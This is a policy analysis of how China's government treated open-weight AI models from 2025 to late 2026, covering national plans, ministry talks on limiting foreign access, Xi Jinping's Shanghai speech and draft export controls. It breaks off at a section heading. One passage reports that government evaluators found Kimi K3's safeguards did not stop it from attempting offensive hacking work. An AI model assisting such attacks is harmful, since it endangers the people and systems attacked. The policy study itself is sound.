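Li also warned that AI could become "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", Sobhan (2025) reported in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*. He did not name the United States, but he mentioned a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent. His idea of openness therefore included other countries' willingness to sell to China, which a government can want even while planning to keep its own best models at home.

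Alongside the speech, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Li also said that the world urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security, two goals that Chinese officials usually mention together. He did not apply this to open models, for instance by saying that some might be too dangerous to publish.

### The American plan of the same week

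On 23 July, three days before the Shanghai launch, President Trump presented the US AI Action Plan, which also favours open models. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) found this surprising, because the leading American companies had mostly kept their models closed. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, was the main exception. The plan's stated aim was "leading open models founded on American values", and Chatham House read it as an attempt to win back ground from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek's.

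The two plans differ on almost everything else. China's names the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, while the American plan criticises the UN for promoting burdensome rules. The American plan is a domestic document that assigns work to federal agencies. It aims to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and to have the Commerce Department check AI models for Communist Party talking points. An expert quoted on CNBC said that two camps were forming. Zhang and Chen set out to rebut those remarks, and cited a Chinese expert who instead described a contest of visions in which openness put China on the side of the wider world.

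Both governments had reasons to praise open models, and those reasons had little to do with their most advanced systems. People abroad who build on a country's models tend to stay with them, and free models attract people who can't afford a hosted service or don't trust one. China was ahead in open models and wanted credit for it, while the United States wanted to catch up. Neither plan required laboratories to publish anything.

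The US plan also endorsed open models, but hardly anyone took it to mean that OpenAI or Anthropic would publish the weights of their best models, and Chatham House noted that the same plan called for controls on advanced chips. Washington could sincerely favour open models and still expect the most capable ones to stay closed. Beijing's similar endorsement is therefore weak evidence of China's plans for its own most capable models.

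In July 2025 several of the strongest Chinese models were free to download, while the strongest American ones were not. These releases are better evidence about openness than either country's plan, but Chinese companies had made them for their own reasons and could reverse course with their next model. The Chinese government had not yet told its ministries what to do about open models, which the State Council took up in August.

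## The AI+ initiative and the new Five-Year Plan, August 2025 to March 2026

On 26 August 2025, a month after the Shanghai conference, the government released the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the Opinions that set out the AI+ policy. They went to every province and ministry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) was to coordinate the work. Most of the document is about getting people to use AI, and only one paragraph, of four sentences, concerns open source. Unlike the national plans of 2017 and 2021, it lists models, alongside tools and datasets, among the things that developers should pool and open up.

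### Targets for using AI

The State Council set targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps without someone approving each step. For 2035 the Council set only a general goal, that China will have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy and smart society".

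USSC, a research centre at the University of Sydney, points out that the policy gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. Penetration could mean the share of devices sold, of households or of companies, and a phone with an AI assistant might count even if its owner never uses the assistant. USSC still expects the tight deadline to push institutions into starting AI projects quickly.

Neither target concerns how capable Chinese models are. The Opinions cover six fields (science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation) in seventeen numbered items, on subjects including crop breeding, elder care and carbon markets. One of the eight paragraphs that follow, on supporting conditions, is about models. There the State Council backs basic theory, several technical routes, new model architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. It does not set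 a goal of matching the best American systems or mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The paragraph on computing power is closer to what a frontier laboratory would want, since it calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But much of it is about making computing power widely available, by linking data centres, matching supply with demand and keeping the service affordable.

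Much of AI+ does not need the best models. A factory that inspects parts or a clinic that summarises records can often manage with a previous-generation model. The government could therefore pursue nearly all of AI+ with open models while the most capable ones stayed closed.

### The open-source paragraph, measure by measure

The paragraph begins with support for open-source AI communities, the groups of developers who share and improve each other's work, but does not assign the job to anyone. The industry ministry was the obvious candidate because it had already backed OpenAtom and Gitee, and it took up the task in a January 2026 document on AI in manufacturing. Li Qiang then promised in his March 2026 Work Report to "support the development of open-source AI communities". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute quotes this promise in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year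 Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert comments. Officials did pass the instruction along, but it is harder to show whether any community got money or staff because of it.

The State Council next calls for pooling and opening models, tools and datasets, and for cultivating good open-source projects, again without naming anyone. Pooling can mean putting existing models on one site, at no loss to their developers, or publishing models that companies would otherwise have kept private, possibly at a considerable loss. The wording fits either meaning, and it does not mention weights or distinguish frontier models from smaller ones. The clearest case of pooling, a platform run by state-owned companies, opened a month before the Opinions came out.

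The State Council also calls for efforts to "establish and improve evaluation and incentive mechanisms" for open-source contributions, which could matter more to a company than anything else in the paragraph. If publishing a model earned a laboratory cheaper computing time or an advantage in bidding for government contracts, its managers would have to weigh that against the sales they might lose. But the text does not specify who would judge the contributions or what the reward would be, and there is little public sign that any ministry has settled either point. The January document on manufacturing also has a paragraph on open source, but it does not mention rewards for contributors.

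The State Council's most specific task is for universities, which it encourages but does not require to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects and to count such work as a professional achievement for lecturers. This is a sensible way to get more people to maintain shared software, which academic careers seldom reward. The follow-up looks thin. The industry ministry wants more of the campus tours on which the OpenAtom Foundation recruits students for open-source work, but these began in 2023 and are no substitute for course credit. The new Five-Year Plan was a natural place to repeat the idea, but its section on assessing researchers, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, makes new technologies and products a basis for promotion without mentioning open-source contributions.

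The next measure supports companies, universities and research institutes in exploring "inclusive and efficient" ways of applying open source, but it creates almost no obligations for anyone. The last sentence calls for an open-source technology system and community that are "open to the world", and for projects and development tools with international influence. A separate passage on global cooperation includes promises to "push for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible" and to help developing countries build up their own AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had already released open models with considerable international influence, so private companies had largely met that goal before the State Council set it.

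The State Council's security conditions are general, and none deals specifically with downloadable weights. The overall requirements list "security and controllability" right after "openness and sharing". Later, the document calls for forward-looking risk assessment, monitoring, emergency response, a system that manages AI by category and grade, and improvements to the existing security assessments and filings. As issued in August 2025, it encouraged developers to publish and added no new check for them to pass first.

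### Eight agencies on AI in manufacturing

Ministries then wrote plans for their own fields. On 7 January 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) posted a plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Seven other agencies signed it, including the NDRC, the internet regulator, the education ministry and the Ministry of Commerce.

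By 2027 the agencies want three to five general-purpose models deeply integrated into manufacturing, along with 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 widely used typical applications. They also want a "globally leading open-source and open" (开源开放) ecosystem, but they set no number for it. Officials will probably pay more attention to the 1,000 agents than to the ecosystem, because nobody has defined what "leading" means.

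The paragraph on open source is more practical than the State Council's. It calls for projects that cover models, datasets and agents, and for cloud companies and other service providers to help factories use them. It also calls for licences designed for AI, which are needed because the usual open-source licences were written mainly for code, and it is often unclear how they apply to weights or training data. The agencies hope to use such licences to build a new "open-source rules-based order" for AI, which would give China more say over terms that Western organisations have mostly written so far.

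Other parts of the document have little to do with openness, and some may work against it. MIIT wants two or three "ecosystem-dominating" companies with global influence, and a company can dominate with either an open or a closed product. It also wants better protection for industrial models and their training data. Steelworks and shipyards usually treat their process data as trade secrets, so many of the specialised models built for them will probably stay private.

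The US-China Business Council's briefing *Implications of the AI+ Manufacturing Initiative* expects problems in carrying out the policy, including companies that keep their data in separate silos, tighter public budgets and "performative adoption", which presumably means installing AI to please officials. Support for open source could become performative too, because a ministry that needs to report progress can count conferences and campus tours much more easily than it can persuade a company to publish its best model.

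### The Huanxin platform

State-owned companies had started pooling models before the State Council called for it. In late July 2025 the telecom operator China Mobile unveiled a platform called AI Huanxin in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025). The ministries that guided the project included the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the central government's companies. Huanxin gives companies, universities and individual developers one place to find models, data and computing power, and to train and deploy their own systems.

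By China Mobile's count, the platform opened with 274 open-source models and ten proprietary ones. It had five types of general datasets and thirteen industry datasets, in fields including energy, finance and defence. The three big state telecom operators contributed more than 2,000 Chinese-made AI processors. More than 90 companies and more than 50 universities had joined. China Mobile also published forty promising uses for AI, from sixteen industries, for others to copy.

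The collection helps small companies that would struggle to find and compare so many models themselves. But most of the 274 were presumably public already, so Huanxin probably made them easier to use in China without adding much to what anyone could download. The ten proprietary models show that a developer could take part without publishing weights. China Mobile's chairman, Yang Jie, described the platform as a way to speed up the development of Chinese chips, which depends partly on having users.

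*AI 2027* forecasts that China will pool computing power for one secret project, whereas the telecom operators pooled theirs for many outsiders to use. Still, Huanxin, with about 2,000 processors, is a small demonstration that state-owned companies can combine their equipment when ministries want them to.

### Vouchers and subsidies

MIIT encourages local governments to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce the cost of renting processors or using models. MIIT does not set the amounts. The State Council had told regions to adapt the policy to local conditions, so a company's support depends a good deal on where it is and how much money its city has left.

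Neither kind of voucher rewards a developer for publishing weights. Compute vouchers help users of open models, because a free model still costs money to run. Model vouchers could work against open models if companies mainly spend them on hosted services, where buying a closed model makes as much sense as buying an open one.

The incentives whose size is known favour Chinese hardware. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management reports in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Provinces and cities have added incentives that also consistently favour domestic hardware.

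These payments can still affect developers who publish their models. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, adapted its GLM models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the Five-Year Plan was final. Sun attributes this to large public contracts, which in practice had come to require models that run on Chinese hardware. A closed model that ran on the same chips would presumably have qualified too.

Sun also sees DeepSeek's openness as a commercial bet. A company short of computing power can reasonably give its model away and compete on efficiency, and this happened to suit the state. If a company lost a subsidy when it kept its next model closed, that would be much better evidence than the releases themselves that the government wanted openness for its own sake.

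### What the Party's proposal left out

The CCP Central Committee adopted its proposal for the next Five-Year Plan, *Drawing Up the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development* (2025), on 23 October 2025. The proposal carries more authority than the AI+ Opinions, and the word 开源 ("open source") does not appear in its full Chinese text.

The closest phrase is in item 12, which calls for a "globally competitive open innovation ecosystem", in CSET's translation. The Chinese word for "open" here is 开放 (openness), not 开源 (open source). The drafters probably meant openness to foreign scientists, because in the Chinese text of the finished plan the same phrase opens a section of chapter 9 about working with them and letting them use Chinese research facilities.

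Item 14 of the proposal calls for the full implementation of AI+, which includes the open-source paragraph, so the Central Committee endorsed open source indirectly. The proposal explicitly mentions the use of AI in research, industry, culture, public welfare and governance. Elsewhere it lists AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national-security capabilities, and it calls for better export controls and security reviews. It does not connect either point to open models.

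The omission of open source suggests that it got into the Five-Year Plan through the government's drafting and not through the Party's published instructions. It is not a sign of hostility, because the document covers everything from grain to the armed forces in 61 items and has to leave most things out.

### Open source in the new Five-Year Plan

The outline that the legislature approved in March 2026 has a sixteen-character sentence on open source at the end of chapter 13, section 1, which is about joining the digital economy to the real economy. It follows a sentence about helping small and medium-sized companies go digital, and reads 推进开源体系建设，完善开源运行机制. In EUCLERA's translation, the state will "strengthen the open-source ecosystem and refine the mechanisms supporting its operations". The word translated as "ecosystem" is 体系, or "system", which sounds a little more like something the state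 would organise than "ecosystem" does.

Box 10, which lists the parts of the AI+ initiative, also mentions open source. Item 06, on global cooperation, proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization and a platform for AI cooperation under the Belt and Road. It then calls for an open-source technology system and community open to the world. The Chinese wording, which Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* prints beside a machine translation, closely matches the last sentence of the State Council's open-source paragraph, so the drafters probably took it from there. Neither passage in the outline mentions contributor rewards, university credit or the pooling of models.

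The 14th plan listed things for companies to open up, such as source code. The new outline is more ambitious, aiming for a whole system that is open to the world, but it has no such list. An official could cite the outline to support publishing weights, or just as easily to support a better code-hosting site.

One of the two passages appears under industrial upgrading and the other under diplomacy. The section of chapter 12 on models and algorithms and the part of chapter 8 on frontier technology do not mention open source. Chapter 12 encourages new architectures, agents and the exploration of "general AI", without specifying whether developers should publish the results. This is compatible with open frontier models, which Chinese companies were already releasing when the plan was drafted. But as Chorzempa notes, the plan also leaves laboratories such as Alibaba's free to become more closed.

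Li Qiang was warmer in his Work Report at the same legislative session, crediting Chinese models with having "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem", in the translation that Chorzempa quotes. A Work Report reviews the past year and sets tasks for the next one, so companies can see from this praise what the government liked in 2025, but it does not bind the government for the rest of the decade.

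Chapter 14 of the outline contains provisions that could later affect model releases. It calls for risk management over the whole life of an AI system and for stronger registration and security assessment. It also proposes rules dividing rights and responsibilities among developers, operators and users. These rules could deter companies from publishing weights if the original developer stayed responsible for what others did with a copy, or reassure them if most of the burden fell on whoever runs the model.

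### A restrained plan or an ambitious one

Specialists disagree about how strongly the outline promotes AI. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, Chen (2026) called its tone "remarkably subdued". Chen found this odd because Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models, according to an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

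Chorzempa came to nearly the opposite view. The outline mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, and uses military metaphors about storming fortified positions. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks AI has gone from one priority among many to "the organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation.

Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, also finds restraint, specifically about AGI. The outline encourages developers to explore paths towards 通用人工智能. Costigan reads this as "general-purpose" AI, a tool with many uses, and contrasts it with the human-like intelligence that American laboratories talk about. The 2026 Work Report left the term out, which suggests to Costigan that officials see it as a longer-term goal. Triolo translates the same words as artificial general intelligence and lists them among the plan's notable features. Since 通用人工智能 is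 also the usual Chinese term for AGI, the wording alone doesn't show which reading is right. Costigan calls the passage the closest the plan gets to mentioning AGI, but Box 8 also promises a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as part of brain research.

They disagree largely because they were looking for different things. The outline has a great deal about using AI and very little about building the most powerful kind, and its passages on computing power reflect this. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the planned national computing network is meant to send work to underused data centres, because American export controls have made advanced chips scarce. The outline calls only for feasibility studies of ultra-large clusters, which would be more useful for training frontier models.

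This restraint is weak evidence about a secret programme, since a government that had one would be unlikely to describe it in a published plan. The chapter on companies is somewhat more informative. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, points out that in it the government promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes, partners and spending on state-funded projects. A leadership that expected to merge the country's AI laboratories before 2030 would have had little reason to promise this, although the promise covers only state-funded projects and officials could withdraw it.

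## Talks on limiting downloads and Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech, June to August 2026

Beijing's plans up to March 2026 attached only general security conditions to open source. That summer, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to keep foreigners from getting China's best models. Xi Jinping then gave a speech in Shanghai calling for both open source and tighter control of AI. By the end of August, neither the talks nor the speech had led to a rule, and Chinese companies were still releasing open models.

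### An earlier warning about downloadable models

Chinese experts had published some of the arguments against open models the previous autumn. On 15 September 2025, three weeks after the AI+ Opinions, two bodies under the internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. They were TC260, a committee that drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT-CC, the national centre for computer emergencies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the framework the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights.

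The drafters worried that a flaw in an open model could spread into everything other developers build on it, and might get worse as it spreads. They also worried that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models", because they could start from a capable model that somebody else had paid for.

The drafters propose one countermeasure, better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It also does little to stop criminals, who can retrain a model that has no security flaws. Another proposal, to keep sensitive material on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the training data, would be more useful for open models, since users cannot easily extract what a model never learned. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* summarises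 the other safeguards. Many of them, such as returning to an earlier version, keeping logs of use and switching a system off in an emergency, suit hosted services better because a developer cannot apply them to a copy on someone else's computer.

The framework is a technical document without legal force, and companies that publish weights, including Alibaba, helped with it. It still matters to developers because TC260 turns such documents into standards. The first version came out in September 2024, and in January 2025 the committee published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* was discussing a third version by 23 September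 2026.

### The meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

Potkin (2026), in *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported for Reuters on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials from the planning agency, the NDRC, also attended. Potkin relied on three anonymous sources who knew about the discussions. Neither the ministries nor the companies responded to requests for comment.

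Two of the three people said that participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and "more open" ones. Two said that officials were still working out the scope and that the limits might cover only future models. Only one mentioned a proposal to make leaking or stealing AI technology an offence under China's national security law, and that person also said officials had raised the idea of restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Potkin could not establish how any limits on access would work or whether they would take effect.

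A company that hosts a closed model can refuse foreign customers and keep serving Chinese ones. But anyone in China who downloads an open model can send it abroad, so the only dependable way to limit overseas access is not to publish the weights. That would also deprive Chinese developers of free copies, unless companies supplied the weights privately to approved users in China.

According to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), no existing Chinese rule gave regulators a standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it. Trivium China thinks Beijing wanted the kind of influence over releases that Washington had begun to exercise. In June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, the American company Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it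 switched both models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos, which Anthropic designed for cybersecurity professionals.

Two of Potkin's sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, which Washington might use to attack weaknesses in Chinese software. Keeping Chinese models within China would not protect it from an American model, but Trivium China argues that it might protect China from other attackers. People without access to the best American models could use an equally capable Chinese one against China, or against a third country that would then blame China. This worry had some basis. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 had alarmed security researchers because it made advanced hacking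 so much cheaper.

Other measures that year suggest a different motive, keeping valuable technology out of foreign hands. In April the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that some AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. New rules in early June tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The talks about models fit this pattern fairly well, because the Ministry of Commerce, which led them, runs export controls, and Potkin does not list the internet regulator, which had guided the work on the safety framework, among the participants.

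Trivium China warned that cutting off foreign access to all new models could badly damage China's competitiveness, because foreigners use Chinese models that are cheap and good enough for many low-risk jobs. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* added that restrictions would also hurt China diplomatically, since Beijing had been offering open models to poorer countries as a tool for development.

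The meetings are evidence for one part of *AI 2027*'s forecast, because ministries were seriously considering whether to keep frontier models from foreigners. The meetings offer little support for the rest of the forecast, since officials were consulting competing companies about access, and none of Potkin's sources mentioned merging laboratories or pooling computing power. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai could stop publishing weights and still compete with one another at home.

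### A three-tier scheme from legal scholars

Potkin suggested that a legal roundtable in May might offer hints about what officials had in mind. The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court convened the roundtable to discuss open-source AI, and an official court journal published a summary. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) trace the best-known proposal to one participant, Chen Bing of Nankai University.

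Chen would sort open-source technology into three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier and strategically important technology would face a security assessment and real export controls. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would share it only within a strictly controlled group. Potkin describes this last option as restricting the technology to domestic use.

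The effect would depend on where officials drew the lines. If "frontier" meant any model near the top of the rankings, nearly all the releases that had made Chinese AI popular abroad would need to be approved first, though reviewers might approve nearly every one. Huang Li, another scholar, proposed judging models by what they can do, and forbidding companies to publish any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Those capabilities are easier to test than strategic importance, but the ban on models that help find vulnerabilities could cover almost any model that is good at programming.

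At the roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that regulators lose track of weights once a company publishes them, but also called open weights "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. Cheung and Wang explain that banks, government offices and the armed forces can run a model offline on secret data only if they have the weights. This gives the state a good reason to want weights available inside China, but a weaker reason to let foreigners download them, because a domestic-only tier would meet the need.

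A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the most advanced models changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run such models on a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. Z.ai benefits from publishing, and the argument will get weaker if Chinese models catch up or need less computing power to run.

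None of these proposals was government policy. The Supreme People's Court does not write export rules, and hosting scholars does not mean it adopted their ideas. Cheung and Wang say in their summary that Beijing is "converging" on tiers, but in their conclusion they more cautiously describe the scheme as a conversation among legal scholars and in Party media. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the reasoning to a general audience. This shows that the idea had become acceptable to discuss in public, but not that any ministry had chosen it.

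### What Xi said on 17 July

Ten days after Potkin's report, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time. He had made most of his earlier detailed remarks on AI in closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. His Shanghai speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System*, addressed foreign governments as well as his own officials.

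Xi made four points, on openness and innovation, security and control, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. In Sheehan's copy of the official English text, he mentions open source once, in the first point, saying that "we" should seize a historic opportunity to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then moves on to upgrading traditional industries.

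Xi used "we" to mean all countries, since he had introduced the four points as China's view of what every country should do. Li Qiang had made more of a promise at the same conference a year earlier, when he said that China itself was ready to increase its open-source efforts. When Xi later discussed China's own record, he praised the AI+ initiative and smart manufacturing. His specific offers to developing countries were 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but no downloadable models.

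In his second, longer point, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He also named "inherent and secondary risks", a phrase that Sheehan thinks first became prominent through the 2025 safety framework. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flaws in a model, while secondary risks come from its wider effects, including misuse. Xi was therefore using language from a document that discussed the dangers of open models, though he did not apply it to them.

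The same passage opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Sheehan reads as a dig at the United States. If Potkin's source was right, officials had just been discussing whether to treat leaking Chinese AI technology as a national security offence.

Near the end of the speech, Xi quoted an old saying that the wise adapt to changes and the knowledgeable act according to circumstances. He then called the pace of AI "staggering" and said that measures against loss of control needed constant refinement. Sheehan provides a more literal translation, in which Xi says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve those measures. Sheehan took the saying to mean that the plan Xi had just set out was the current one and that China had to be ready to change it, but admitted he might be reading too much into it.

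### How specialists read the speech

In the speech, Xi promised no open releases, set no task for a ministry and said far more about control than about open source. Webster describes observers who took his line on open source as proof that China was "doubling down" on open releases whatever the risks, but the wording does not support that reading.

Sheehan's view that Xi restated existing policy fits the wording best. But the leadership had probably not decided to end open releases soon, because Xi's drafters kept the 2023 line in July 2026 when they could have dropped it, and they must have known that foreigners were watching for a retreat. Sheehan drew roughly the same conclusion, reading the line as a sign that China was "not going to close up tomorrow".

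Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short expert comments on the conference, that open source would continue, with more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. Schaefer thought Beijing would keep open source because it had a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while the United States lacked cheap open alternatives. Xi's call for new laws and monitoring supports the forecast of more regulation. Testing before release is Schaefer's own inference, because Xi did not say when anyone should test a model or what should happen if it failed. A developer could satisfy everything in the speech by monitoring a service after launch.

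Webster argues that the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. This is the most convincing account of where policy stood. Xi presented both without ranking them, and officials were privately discussing limits at the time. The account is less useful for prediction, because the usual pairing of development with security is consistent with a ban, a licence or no action. Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when security risks that they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

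Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who co-wrote the 2021 study of Chinese open source, noted that Xi's speech contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. At a Politburo study session in January, Xi had raised the danger for future technologies in general. Arcesati found it unclear whether the reported limits on open models came from fear of badly behaved AI or fear of losing know-how to foreigners. The speech does not show which, because "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy and Xi did not mention the talks.

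The terms of an actual rule would be better evidence of the government's motive. A government worried about a model running out of control would restrict it at home too, since the danger does not depend on the user's nationality, whereas one protecting its know-how would let Chinese companies use the model freely and restrict only foreign access. The talks concerned overseas access, which fits the protection of know-how better, although a fear of foreign hackers could lead to the same rule.

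Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought Chinese leaders were giving more attention to safety, which they used to mention near the end of their remarks. Xi had also dwelt on AI safety at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. Lu's explanation is that officials could treat the dangers of the underlying models as remote while Chinese models lagged, but no longer can. If that is right, open models were easiest to support when they were weak, and that support will stay under pressure as they improve. Lu added that China still imposed only modest requirements on the models themselves.

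### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization was also founded at the conference, where China had proposed it a year earlier. It is based in Shanghai and began with 29 member countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another body that Beijing created to offer developing countries something before Washington did. The bank offered loans, and in their view the new organisation mainly offers access to models.

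That is partly a guess, because little is known about the organisation or how it will fit into China's wider plans, as Thome (2026) writes in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. Countries don't need to join it to download a Chinese model, and many developers have already downloaded one. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from the Qwen family. Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of members before believing that the organisation was gaining ground, because China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies had not been particularly successful.

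Still, the new organisation makes a complete halt to open releases more damaging for China. Beijing would be withdrawing something valuable from governments that had just joined, after years of criticising the United States for shutting others out. A partial halt would be much less damaging, because members would keep last year's models and most could do a great deal with them. China could therefore keep its most capable models at home and still present itself as the open partner, as long as the models it published remained good enough.

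### Kimi K3 and the releases that followed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke. DigiChina's editors called the timing "seemingly coordinated", but the conference is China's biggest AI event of the year, and a company looking for publicity would have picked the same week. Moonshot's booth also doesn't sound much like a state showcase. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America visited it and found it rather bare, with staff offering visitors a chance to win free use of the model if they followed the company on social media.

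The model tested official tolerance more than R1 had. Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes it as almost as good as the best from Anthropic or OpenAI, and it beat every rival in a blind comparison of coding for websites. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. Moonshot announced the model eleven days before it uploaded the weights, so officials had time to object. It uploaded them a day ahead of schedule.

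Washington accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from American models and threatened investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and argued that distillation was common in both countries. The ministry that had led the talks on restricting open models was now publicly defending a company that had released one. These positions are consistent, because defending a company against foreign sanctions does not commit the ministry to approving that company's next model.

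Webster concludes from the releases of K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 that officials did not see openly releasing these models as an unacceptable risk. That seems right, given that the state could have stopped them. It is less clear what might change officials' minds. Webster doubts that they fear dissidents with downloaded models, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive equipment. Concern about hacking is more likely to change their minds. American and British government evaluators judged that Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking, but found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. Even so, a stronger model is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who also have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China, and officials may doubt that open weights would add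 many such attackers.

A demonstration that AI could help someone create a new pathogen might also alarm the leadership. Officials could then ban the most capable open releases, or let developers keep publishing if they remove dangerous material from their training data. They may also feel they have time. When Webster wrote in August, people in Silicon Valley generally put the best open Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, and several Chinese experts had told him that the Americans would probably run into any serious new danger first. This reasoning holds only if the gap lasts and American companies disclose what went wrong.

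Companies might also close their models without any order from the state. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster attributes this to commercial strategy, since Alibaba rents out computing power and wants customers to use its cloud. In January, the company's engineers, who wanted to publish the weights in full, had argued with managers who cared more about revenue. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top "Max" models and, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from other companies that sell access to them.

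By mid-August, a company that had taken part in the ministry's meetings was more open than it had been in the spring, so officials probably had not ordered an immediate stop. They may still have been preparing limits for later models, as two of Potkin's sources suggested. In October, the Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls.

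## The draft export controls and their treatment of open source, October to December 2026

On 16 October 2026, three months after news got out that officials were discussing limits with leading AI companies, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. They proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the export catalogue. Under the proposal, companies could keep publishing open models with very little paperwork, but a company with a top model would need a permit before putting the weights online. No Chinese rule had previously required such a permit.

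### A proposal and an order

The announcement posted by the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) combines two measures with different legal force. One, the draft catalogue, has 40 new entries, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the entries are not binding until the ministries issue a final version.

The other measure took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone who wants to export a technology listed in the annex must first register the export on the ministry's online platform, even if the export had already begun by 16 October. The requirement applies when a Chinese owner sells the technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad, and when the owner comes under foreign control, as Manus did when Meta bought it. The ministry can add further cases by notice.

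Exporters must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and for roughly how much money. The announcement does not require them to wait for an answer. In a Q&A issued the same day, the ministry's spokesperson said the purpose was to learn how much demand there was for such exports, manage them better and guard against risks. The spokesperson also said exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

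Since mid-October, the ministry has had legal grounds to ask about planned releases, although the controls are only a draft. News reports of "proposed" controls are right about the catalogue, but readers may wrongly conclude that companies had no new duties yet.

### Which models the ministries would restrict

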